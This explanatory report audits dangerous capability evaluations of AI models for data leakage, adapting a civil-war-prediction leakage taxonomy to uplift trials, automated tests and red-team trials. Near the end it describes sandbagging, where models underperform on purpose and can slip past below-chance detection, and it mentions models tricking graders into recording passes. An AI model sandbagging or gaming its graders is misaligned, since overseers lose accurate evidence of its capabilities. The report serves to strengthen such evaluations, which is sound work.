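# Auditing dangerous capability evaluations for data leakage and related errors

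## Data leakage in science and how AI developers test for dangerous capabilities

Data leakage is an error in testing machine-learning models. It occurs when a model's inputs carry a clue to the right answers that exists only because of how somebody collected, split or processed the data. The model uses the clue, scores well on the test, and does worse outside it, where the clue is missing. Similarly, if a teacher builds an exam out of old homework questions, a pupil who has memorised the answers gets a high mark whether or not she understands the subject.

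A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. AI developers run these evaluations before they release a model and use the results to help decide how much protection it needs. Errors can cause a false alarm, where evaluators conclude that a model is more dangerous than it is, or false reassurance, where they conclude that it is less dangerous than it is. Leakage mostly inflates scores, so it would seem to cause false alarms, though some closely related errors have the opposite effect.

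### What leakage is and how often it turns up

Researchers who build a predictive model usually start from a table of cases. Each case has features, such as a patient's age, weight and blood test results, and a target, which is the outcome the researchers want to predict, such as whether the patient later has a stroke. They fit the model to one part of the table, the training set, and measure how well it predicts the target in the rest, the test set. The test score is an estimate of how well the model will do on new cases.

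Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious link between features and the target variable that comes from how the data were gathered, sampled or prepared. The link does not hold in the target distribution, which is the set of cases the researchers want to draw conclusions about, so the test score usually overstates the model's real performance.

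Kapoor and Narayanan, both computer scientists at Princeton University, collected reviews in which researchers had looked for machine-learning errors in their own fields. They found 22 such reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. All 22 reported leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan treat 294 as a lower bound for two reasons. Different fields use different names for the same mistakes, so no keyword search can find all the reviews. Also, most reviewers read only the text of the papers they checked, while many leaks are visible only in the code.

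The count of affected papers has changed between versions of the study, and not always upwards. An earlier preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gave 329 papers from 20 reviews, a figure the journal version replaces. The preprint counted all 62 papers in a review of COVID-19 chest imaging as affected, while the project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, now counts 16 from the same review. The website's running list, last updated in May 2024, includes 648 papers from 41 reviews across 30 fields.

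These totals don't give a rate for science as a whole, because the list includes only reviews that found errors and the shares vary widely among them. A review of legal prediction found errors in 156 of 171 papers, while one of neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. The conclusion of a paper with a leak may still be true, but the evidence supports less than the paper claimed, or the conclusion holds in a narrower set of circumstances. On the same site, Princeton University's researchers say that they don't think anyone is immune, and that Narayanan has had several such failures in his own applied work.

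Leakage persists in science partly because scientists usually have the whole dataset while they build a model, so they can let test information slip into it without noticing. In a prediction contest, by contrast, an outside organiser withholds the test set until the contest closes. Engineers can also check a model by deploying it on a small scale and watching what happens. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that this approach doesn't suit research that aims to learn something about the world. It suits claims about weapons even less, because no responsible evaluator would wait for real-world misuse to find out whether a test was right.

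### The eight types

Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors into eight types across three families, and the labels used here are theirs. The examples come from their paper and, for L1.1 to L1.4 and L3.1, from the field-by-field list on Princeton University's project site.

| Label | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **L1** | **Training and test data are not cleanly separate** | |
| L1.1 | There is no test set: researchers score the model on the data they fitted it to | Family relations: all 15 papers in one review |
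| L1.2 | Researchers pre-process training and test data together | Bioinformatics: six papers |
| L1.3 | Researchers choose the features by looking at the whole dataset | Clinical epidemiology: 48 of 71 papers in one review |
| L1.4 | The same cases appear in both sets | Toxicology: a paper whose authors reported outperforming the reproducibility of animal tests |
| **L2** | **The model uses features it should not have** | Medicine: predicting high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
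| **L3** | **The test set does not come from the distribution of interest** | |
| L3.1 | Temporal leakage: the model learns from data later than the test data | Software engineering: 11 of 58 papers in one review |
| L3.2 | Training and test cases depend on each other | Histopathology: the same patients in both sets, for a claim about new patients |
| L3.3 | Sampling bias: the test cases are unrepresentative | Autism diagnosis: a test that left out borderline cases |

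Types L1.1 and L1.4 are easy to understand, since the model has been trained on the test cases. L1.2 and L1.3 are harder to spot because the model may never be trained on a test case. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 gene measurements for each of 100 patients and keeps the 20 that best track a disease across all 100. Some of the 20 will track it by luck. If she then splits the patients into a training set and a test set, those chance correlations will appear in both and inflate the model's test score. If she had split first and chosen the genes using only the training patients, the lucky ones would have failed to track the disease in the test set. Oversampling, a common way to deal with rare outcomes, causes a similar problem when done before the split. The researcher generates extra rare cases from the existing ones, so near-copies of training cases end up in the test set.

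L2 has no subtypes, because whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem. For example, a model that predicts high blood pressure from the drugs used to treat it will look excellent but be useless for the new patients it was meant for. A doctor who knows that a patient takes these drugs already knows that the patient has the condition. No statistical routine can flag this error, because recognizing it requires knowing what the drugs are for and what information would be available at the time of prediction.

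The third family, sampling bias, stretches the usual meaning of "leakage". Earlier writers didn't count it, but Kapoor and Narayanan include it because they see the same cause (spurious correlation between features and outcome) and the same effect (scores that are too high). The autism example shows the effect clearly enough, since borderline cases are often the hardest to diagnose and leaving them out makes the test easier. The cause is less clear, because removing hard cases doesn't add a clue to the data as duplicating a patient does. The label matters little to an auditor, but the repair is different, because fixing sampling bias means collecting the missing cases rather than just deleting duplicates.

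Whether an L3 error exists depends on what the researchers claim. Using the same patients in training and test is an error if the claim concerns new patients. It is legitimate if the claim concerns later measurements of the same patients, because the target distribution has the same overlap. Sampling bias also depends on the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a subtle case in which models for detecting pneumonia learned from one hospital's images and did not generalise to another's, because the hospitals produced their images in slightly different ways. Testing such a model only at the first hospital would be an error if the researcher claimed accuracy for hospitals in general, but not if the claim covered only that hospital. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish this kind of leakage from a related limitation, in which a result about one population fails to carry over to a similar but distinct one.

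### What happened when somebody fixed the leaks

Most of the reviews only identify errors, but Kapoor and Narayanan also corrected the errors in one field, civil war prediction, and reran the analyses. Political scientists in that field had begun to replace logistic regression with more complex models, and several had reported near-perfect results. Logistic regression gives each feature one weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. The complex models, mainly random forests and boosted trees such as AdaBoost, combine many decision trees and can fit much more complicated patterns.

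Their search covered January 2016 to May 2021 and produced 124 papers. Fifteen of these predicted civil war and tested the predictions on held-out data, and 12 of the 15 had complete code and data available. Kapoor and Narayanan checked all 12 and found errors in four, the only ones whose authors claimed that complex models beat logistic regression. All four had appeared in top-ten journals for political science and international relations.

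Three of the four rely on a measure called AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct warnings against false ones as the cut-off for a warning changes. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case in which war broke out than to a randomly chosen case in which peace held. Random guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1.

Two of the other errors derive from one that David Muchlinski and colleagues made in 2016. Real datasets have gaps, which researchers often fill with estimates, a process called imputation. In this test set, more than 95 per cent of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. The researchers filled the gaps in the training and test data together (L1.2). Kapoor and Narayanan found that the imputation routine had access to the outcome column, which recorded whether each case was a war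 or a peace. It therefore filled the gaps in each test case with values typical of that outcome in the training data. The model then had to predict the outcome from values that already reflected it.

For example, in the original data, war and peace cases overlapped heavily in agricultural exports as a share of the economy. Among the values that the routine filled in, they did not overlap at all. This helped the random forest more than logistic regression, because a forest can learn that peace cases fall within a narrow band of values, while logistic regression can only learn that war becomes more or less likely as a value rises. The leak therefore raised all the models' scores and also favored the random forest in the comparison that the study was meant to make.

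Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the mechanism in a small simulation. They created 1,000 war cases and 1,000 peace cases with a single feature, a made-up income figure:

gdp = N(0, 1) + onset

Here N(0, 1) is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and onset is 1 for war and 0 for peace. They split the cases in half at random, deleted a share of the gdp values, filled the gaps in both halves together, and trained a random forest. They repeated this 100 times for each share from 0 to 95 per cent.

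In a test without leakage, accuracy should fall as data are deleted. With nothing deleted, the best rule is to predict war whenever gdp exceeds 0.5, which is right about 69 per cent of the time. With 95 per cent deleted, the rule works for only one case in twenty and the rest are guesses that are right half the time, so accuracy can't exceed 0.05 × 0.69 + 0.95 × 0.50, or about 51 per cent. In the simulation, measured accuracy rose as more data were deleted and the model depended more on invented values.

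Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood (2017) and Yu Wang (2019) each reused a dataset that Muchlinski's group had released with its missing values filled in, and so inherited its leak. Wang's article was a critique of the Muchlinski study. Muchlinski's group had revised its code in response to this and another critique, but the imputation error remained. Wang had reported an AUC of 0.94 for the best complex models and 0.80 for the best logistic regression. Correcting the error changed these figures to 0.82 and 0.81, reducing the complex models' advantage from 0.14 to 0.01. Even that small lead depends on how Wang split the data, which let the model train on later years than the ones it predicted (L3.1). When Kapoor and Narayanan trained on the years before 1988 and tested on the rest, the best logistic regression did better than AdaBoost, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.77.

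Aaron Kaufman and colleagues (2019) made a different mistake, of type L2: they gave their models several features that encode the outcome. These included other researchers' codings of whether a civil war had begun, counts of civil wars in progress, and the estimated duration of the war, which is blank unless there was one. They also measured performance by accuracy, the share of correct predictions, which is a poor measure when one outcome dominates. In their data, always predicting peace is right 86.1 per cent of the time. Predicting that each year will be like the last is right 97.5 per cent of the time, and none of the corrected models were more accurate than that.

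| Study | Measure | Reported: complex model vs logistic regression | Corrected: complex model vs logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 0.94 vs 0.90 | 0.64 vs 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 vs 0.77 | 0.75 vs 0.79 |
| Wang | AUC | 0.94 vs 0.80 | 0.82 vs 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.990 vs 0.987 | 0.974 vs 0.972 |

(Where a study had several models of one kind, the table gives the best logistic regression and the authors' preferred or best complex model. For Kaufman and colleagues the complex model is AdaBoost.)

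The corrected numbers are better estimates of how predictable civil wars are than the reported ones, but they are still not good estimates. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point about the Muchlinski data, where 95 per cent of the test set is missing and no method of filling it in would make it a good test set. The comparison between models still holds. In all four cases, the apparent superiority of complex models came from the leak. Four is a small number, but the pattern is what one would expect if leaks produce striking results and striking results are more likely to be published.

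According to the preprint, readers could not have found any of the four errors from the text of the articles without the code and data. This is one reason Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors fill in "model info sheets", which are structured arguments that no leak is present. Outsiders cannot tell whether the results are sound in the three papers whose authors did not share complete materials.

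Kapoor and Narayanan also found a separate weakness that was more common than leakage: 9 of the 12 papers gave no significance test or uncertainty estimate when comparing models. Their worked example is a 2020 article by Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis, which reported that a model built on theories of conflict escalation outperformed its rivals, with an AUC of 0.85. Only 11 of the 15,744 rows in the test set were outbreaks of war. AUC averages over those 11 cases, so moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by about 1/11, or 0.09.

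Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the uncertainty in the model's score by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the test set and recomputing the score each time. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, which is from mediocre to superb. One of the rival models had an interval of 0.65 to 0.95, and the differences from all four rivals were well within what chance would produce (p-values from 0.14 to 0.34). The test set contained too few wars to support the ranking, a problem that did not involve leakage.

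### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

Kapoor and Narayanan limit their argument to research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. A dangerous capability evaluation also uses a model's performance as evidence, but for a claim about safety, namely that the model could or could not help somebody do serious harm. A civil war model learns from one table that the researcher can inspect, whereas the models tested for dangerous capabilities are general-purpose language models that have learned from a large part of the internet. Developers usually report the results in a system card, a long document released with the model. They also run much of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, itself, and outside testers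 added to them. In that respect, a developer is more like the scientist who has the whole dataset on her computer than the contest organiser who keeps the test set locked.

**Automated tests** give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, and software scores the answers, sometimes with the help of a second AI model. They are easy to repeat, so a developer can compare every new model on the same test. The score depends on both the model and elicitation, which is how evaluators bring out the model's abilities through prompts, tools, computing power and sometimes extra training. For the September 2026 release, Anthropic ran automated tests in biology and four sets of cybersecurity tasks. It also tested whether a "helpful-only" version of the model, without safeguards, could conduct online influence campaigns. The score fell in the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for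 harmful manipulation. Anthropic nonetheless classed the result as inconclusive, because the test seemed saturated (models score so high that it no longer separates them) and the people being manipulated were simulated.

**Uplift trials** measure what the model adds to a person. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. An uplift trial estimates it by comparing people who have the model with a control group who don't:

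uplift = average score with the model − average score without it

A model that knows a great deal about a subject can still give little uplift if a search engine would have helped the person nearly as much. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of Anthropic's uplift trials. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. By April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview listed two uplift trials, one on laboratory protocols in virology and one on a catastrophic biological scenario,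 along with expert red-teaming and several automated tests.

**Red-team trials** rely on the judgement of specialists, who try to get harmful help from the model, often over long conversations, and then assess how good the help was. "Red-teaming" can also mean trying to break through a model's safeguards, but here it means testing what the model could contribute if it cooperated. Such trials can assess things that no answer key covers, such as whether the model can tell a workable plan from an unworkable one. They usually lack a control group, and the result is an informed opinion, but they can still be the main evidence for a finding. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence from September 2026, concludes that Anthropic's finding on novel weapons rests mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts. In those exercises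 the model failed to supply good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice.

Developers use **capability thresholds** to connect test results to decisions about safeguards. A threshold is a level of ability, written into a developer's safety policy, that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it or the developer can no longer rule out that it has. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (the policy's example is an undergraduate science degree) to obtain and use such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For models at this level, Anthropic plans to maintain filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls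 on who may bypass the filters, continual searches for ways around them, and security measures against theft of the model. A model meets the higher threshold if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon.

In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had passed the lower threshold, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2. Such a judgement is about what the model can do, and the danger to the public also depends on the safeguards around it. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic credited its best model at the time with high levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry. After accounting for its safeguards, it still rated the overall risk from non-novel weapons as very low but not negligible.

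OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Although testing was still under way, OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's agentic uses. Under a rule like this, a developer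 has to strengthen its safeguards if tests show a dangerous ability or are too weak to rule it out.

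## State the claim and translate each leakage type

An auditor needs to know what an evaluator wants to conclude before she can tell whether the evaluation contains an error. A trial with biology students may be poor evidence about a terrorist group, even if it is good evidence about the students. Developers' reports are often too vague for this check. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of reports on models from 2025, gives the example of Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind concluded that the model had no dangerous capabilities relating to weapons of mass destruction because it "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". It published scores on six multiple-choice tests, but it gave no human scores for comparison and didn't say what result would have changed its conclusion.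 Readers couldn't tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

### A checkable claim

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a template for stating a trial's result. The evaluator names the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the effect size and its uncertainty, the comparison, the period, and the limits beyond which the result needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit this template usually goes beyond what the study showed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) adds a decision rule, which defines the effect that would count as material. Evaluators should set this rule before they see the results.

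The claim "The model gives little uplift" leaves nearly all of the template blank. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that a reader might easily summarise that way, but it reports enough detail to fill in the template.

| Part of the claim | What the evaluator should state | Example from Hong and colleagues |
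| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Version, safeguards, tools, number of attempts | Leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in summer 2025, without safety classifiers |
| People | Who they are and what they already know | 153 adults from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques |
| Task | What counts as success | Completing three laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus |
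| Comparison | What the other group had | The internet, with AI tools blocked |
| Conditions | Time, place, help | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, without technical guidance |
| Result | Effect and uncertainty | 5.2 per cent succeeded with the models and 6.6 per cent without them: a ratio of 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Decision rule | The effect that would be too large | For example, a fivefold increase in success |
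| Limits | What the result does not cover | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, more skilled users, later models |

(The decision rule in the table is an illustration, not one that Hong and colleagues set.)

The rewritten claim is that giving novices the leading models of summer 2025 as well as the internet multiplied their success rate by 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62) when they worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. This wording makes the word "little" look doubtful. Only four people succeeded with the models and five without them, so the data fit anything from a success rate about a quarter as high to one 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

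*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers who find no significant difference run an equivalence test, which tests whether the effect lies within bounds fixed in advance. Its example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety is a fivefold increase. The interval in the laboratory trial lies wholly below five, so the trial supports "less than fivefold" but not "less than double". The bound belongs in the claim because the choice of bound can decide the conclusion.

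The claim should also specify whether the effect is a ratio or a difference. Rises from 1 to 5 per cent and from 50 to 54 per cent both add four percentage points, but the first is a fivefold increase and the second only 1.08-fold. If some participants succeed with the model and none succeed without it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the highest scrutiny. In a small trial this can happen by chance, since it takes only one success in ten with the model and none in ten without it.

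Words like "novice" also need defining. For biology, Gupta and colleagues accepted people who had completed at least one relevant college course but did not have a degree in the life sciences. That excludes biology graduates, but Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons covers them. Specifying the task matters as much. Gupta and colleagues tested plans for four kinds of weapon and confirmed material uplift for only one, radiological weapons, so whether the claim "the model gives uplift" was true would have depended on the weapon.

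The comparison is harder to define because ordinary tools keep changing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, so an internet-only group may get some AI help. That help belongs in the comparison if the claim is about what a new model adds to the tools people already have, but not if it is about what AI adds in total. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run uplift studies. One described a "boiling frog" problem, in which a slowly moving baseline hides a large change. If each of five successive models adds four points to people's scores, five trials that each compare a model with the previous one will all report a gain of four points, although the total gain is 20.

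An automated test has no participants, so more depends on how the evaluators set up the model. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that "the model cannot do X" describes the test setup rather than the model, unless the evaluator reports the elicitation budget. This budget consists of the software around the model and its version, the computing allowance, the number of attempts, and how the evaluators combined the attempts. Only 13 per cent of the 38 evaluation documents they audited reported all of it. That figure is rough, because the two outside coders agreed on the code for elicitation in only about half the documents.

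Auditors could borrow a rule that Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) used to review 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap*. They recorded each attack on a model together with the version attacked, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. Where such details were missing, they kept only a narrower claim. If a developer writes that its model can't solve a task but doesn't give the number of attempts, an auditor should record only that the model failed in that setup.

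A red-team trial can prove that a dangerous ability exists. Gupta and colleagues note that without a comparison, it can't show how much the model would help non-experts in general. A single case is enough to establish a checkable claim such as "A virologist obtained a workable plan in ten hours." If the virologist fails, the trial shows only that this person didn't find a way in that time.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues against testing such claims and says uplift studies should instead describe how AI changes what people do, because regulators and designers don't yet face a yes-or-no decision that depends on the result of such a test. But capability thresholds do create such decisions, as OpenAI's response to Astra shows. Description is still valuable, for example in showing which step of a task the model helped with, but it also requires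 stating the group of people, the task and the comparison.

### The eight types in each kind of evaluation

The table applies Kapoor and Narayanan's eight labels to the three kinds of evaluation. "Strict" means their definition fits the AI model directly. "Analogy" means it fits only if people take the place of the model, or if trial groups or judges take the place of training and test data. An upward arrow marks an error that makes the model look more dangerous, a downward arrow marks one that makes it look less dangerous, and a double arrow marks one that can do either.

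| Type | Automated tests | Uplift trials | Red-team trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1.1 No test set | The developer trains the model on the test questions and reports its score on them. Strict ↑ | No close counterpart | Specialists measure how often a prompt works in the same conversations they used to develop it. Strict ↑ |
| L1.2 Joint pre-processing | Evaluators reword each question several times, then split the versions between tuning and test. Strict ↑ | Graders adjust the marking scheme after seeing both groups' work. Analogy ↕ | No close counterpart |
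| L1.3 Selection on test data | Evaluators choose a prompt by its test score. Strict ↑ | Researchers choose which outcome to report after seeing the results. Analogy ↕ | Evaluators choose which conversations to report after reading them. Analogy ↕ |
| L1.4 Duplicates | Test questions, or reworded copies, are in the training data. Strict ↑ | The trial uses a stand-in task whose worked answer is in the training data. Strict ↑ | Specialists reuse questions on which the developer trained the model. Strict ↕ |
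| L2 Illegitimate features | Somebody left the answer in the test environment. Strict ↑ | Only the group with the model gets instructions that contain hints about the task. Analogy ↑ | An expert's question gives away part of the answer, and the claim is about novices. Strict ↑ |
| L3.1 Temporal leakage | Evaluators ask the model to discover a software flaw that became public before its training ended. Strict ↑ | The developer updates the model during the trial. Analogy ↕ | Specialists credit the model with an original idea that somebody published before its training ended. Strict ↑ |
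| L3.2 Dependence | Several questions come from one paper, which the model also trained on. Strict ↑ | Control participants use AI, or get tips from people who have the model. Analogy ↓ | Specialists compare notes but count as separate opinions. Analogy ↕ |
| L3.3 Sampling bias | Evaluators leave out the hardest steps of the real task. Strict ↑ | Student volunteers stand in for attackers. Analogy ↕ | A few available specialists stand in for everyone an attacker could recruit. Analogy ↕ |

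Choosing a prompt by its test score (L1.3) is the same mistake as choosing genes by looking at all the patients. Suppose evaluators try 20 prompts on 100 questions, and each prompt would solve half the questions in the long run. Luck gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations too high, so the evaluators will report roughly 59 per cent. On fresh questions, the same prompt will average 50 per cent. It is reasonable to search for a good prompt, because attackers can try many too, but it is a mistake to use the winning score as an estimate of what the prompt can do.

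An answer file in the test environment is an illegitimate feature (L2) because a real target wouldn't come with one. Grader gaming looks similar, and Angulo and colleagues distinguish the two by asking whether the model learned something about the answer or only affected how the scorer treated it. A model that tricks the scoring program into recording a pass has learned nothing about the answer, so its score is too high, but not from leakage.

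In a red-team trial, a specialist may give the model a clue by putting part of the answer into a precise question. Novices could not write that question, so if the claim is about them, the clue will be missing in real use. The same question is legitimate if the claim is about other specialists.

Drawing several test questions from one source paper counts as leakage under L3.2 only if the model also trained on that paper or the evaluators tuned their setup on other questions from it, because L3.2 concerns dependence between training and test data. Otherwise the score is right on average but less certain than it looks. If a model tends to get all of a paper's questions right or all of them wrong, 100 questions from ten papers give little more information than ten questions, one from each paper. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers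 from 1981 to 2024, lists this kind of violated independence among the known reasons why significance tests mislead.

Reusing old red-team questions (L1.4) is the only strict entry that can either overstate or understate a model's capability. If the developer trained the model to answer those questions, the model will look more capable than it is. If the developer trained it to refuse them, it may refuse the familiar wording and still answer new questions on the same subject.

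Control participants who use AI are a clear case of a mere analogy, because nothing about the answers has reached the model. Instead, part of the control group has received the treatment, which shrinks the comparison:

measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

Here c is the share of control participants who benefit from AI as fully as the treatment group does. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of 76 control participants reported using AI occasionally. Even if all four had benefited fully, a true uplift of 20 points would have shown up as 19. If half the control group had benefited fully, it would have shown up as 10.

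### Which way the errors push

The main difference from science is which result people want. A political scientist with a new forecasting model hopes for a high score, and leakage gives her one. A developer that wants to release a model hopes for a low score on a dangerous capability evaluation. Leakage then causes a false alarm, which the developer has a strong reason to investigate. An error that lowers the score gives the developer the result it wanted, and people tend to check such results less carefully. But developers also like to advertise capable models, and an outside evaluator may hope to find something striking, so an auditor should ask in each case who would have welcomed the result.

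The rule that leakage inflates scores applies only to errors that meet the definition of leakage. Twelve of the thirteen entries in the table that strictly meet it make the model look more dangerous. Of the nine that are only analogous to leakage, one clearly has that effect, and seven could make the model look either more or less dangerous.

The taxonomy has no category for two important causes of false reassurance, so the table omits them. One is weak elicitation. A random forest needs no elicitation, but a language model may fail a task at first and solve it on a later try. If a model solves a task on 10 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. AI Lab Watch reports that DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow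 several attempts. On one set of cyber tasks, other researchers raised a Meta model's score from 5 to 100 per cent with better elicitation. AI Lab Watch doesn't think the Meta model was dangerous, but the low score was not evidence that it was safe.

The other is deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) examines a detection method from clinical psychology. On a test with four options per question, a person who knows none of the answers will get about a quarter right, so a score well below that suggests that the test-taker knows the answers and is avoiding them. When researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. An auditor who looked only for scores below chance could miss this kind of underperformance.

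Errors in opposite directions may cancel out, but an auditor can't count on it. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50 per cent, leaked questions add 20 points, and weak prompts take 20 away. The reported score is correct by accident. An auditor who removes the leaked questions but leaves the prompts alone will lower the score to 30, giving false reassurance about what the model can do.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science and be large enough to detect a worrying effect at least 95 per cent of the time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Claiming that a model lacks a capability therefore requires more evidence than claiming that it has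 one. False alarms still matter, because they can delay useful models and lead people to discount later warnings.

### Whether the analogy is too loose

A critic could object that evaluators don't need labels from civil war prediction. Researchers who run trials already have terms for their errors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses a standard framework for checking whether a study measured the right thing, whether the treatment caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere, and whether the statistics support it. If control participants use AI, the study may not show what the treatment caused, and a result from student volunteers may not apply to other people. Paskov and colleagues sorted nine problems in uplift studies in a similar way and judged only one, a model that changes during the study, to be specific to language models.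 Calling such problems "leakage" could mislead, since the word suggests an inflated score. For automated tests, Angulo and colleagues have a more specialised scheme that sorts contamination by the precaution it gets around.

This objection is largely right about uplift trials, where only one entry in the table is strict. For those trials, an auditor should use the trial researchers' terms and work out the direction of each error separately. The objection is much weaker for automated tests. Choosing a prompt using the test questions is the same error as choosing features using the test data, because the evaluator has used the test to build the thing being tested. The fix is also the same, which is to score it again on fresh data. The L2 entry for red-team trials is useful because people don't usually think of an expert's question as a source of contamination, and an auditor who asks what information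 the model received will notice it.

More generally, Kapoor and Narayanan put the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. They ask researchers to argue that the test data stayed separate from training, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the distribution of interest. A developer can make the same arguments about a dangerous capability evaluation. The developer would explain why nothing from the test shaped the model or its setup, why the model and the participants had only what an attacker would have, and why the tested people and tasks resemble the threat. The developer would also need to argue that the evaluators brought out the best the model could do, which Kapoor and Narayanan had no reason to ask for.

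## Check whether test material shaped the model or the test setup

An auditor checking whether a score reflects ability should look for two problems. One is training contamination, which occurs when test questions, or material that gives away their answers, get into the model's training data. The other occurs when the evaluator adjusts the prompts, the tools or the choice of model on the same tasks that produce the reported score. The evaluator's own records hold the evidence of these adjustments, but evidence of contamination is in the training data, which outsiders rarely see.

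### Four ways into the training data

Angulo and colleagues sort training contamination into four types by what the leaked material is about. They order the types so that the usual remedy for each one does not remove the next. The biology examples in this table are illustrations.

| Type | What the model trained on | Biology example | What closes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | The test question, in any form | Somebody posted the questions and answers online | Keeping the questions private and removing copies from the training data |
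| Derivative | The document behind the question | The evaluator wrote the question from a published paper | Unpublished sources, or questions that require combining several sources |
| Temporal | The later event that settled the answer | The question asks for the result of an experiment that has since appeared in a journal | Questions that were still open when training ended |
| Distributional | Many questions built the same way | The question follows a familiar pattern, such as a procedure with one wrong step | Altered versions that need the same skill |

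Keeping test questions private doesn't stop a model from recalling the answers from published sources. Suppose an evaluator writes two questions from each of 50 published laboratory papers, asking why a procedure failed or what to change. She keeps all 100 on a locked computer, so no model has trained on them, but the models have probably trained on the papers. A model may then answer a question about a failed procedure by recalling the researchers' explanation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, makes the same point about tests that ask a model to reproduce or rediscover published findings, since the training data very probably include the papers.

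She could instead ask about experiments that had no published result when she wrote the questions. That avoids leakage from the papers, but only for models whose training ended before the results came out. Even then, her questions may follow a pattern that the model has seen thousands of times. The model might learn to pick out the altered step in a procedure because altered steps tend to read oddly, without understanding the biology. Angulo and colleagues treat this fourth type differently from the first three, which inflate the score, because it changes what the score measures.

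A reworded question still counts as direct contamination, because keeping the original private would have prevented it. Rewording can do as much damage as copying. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level, while filters that looked for matching text missed the reworded questions.

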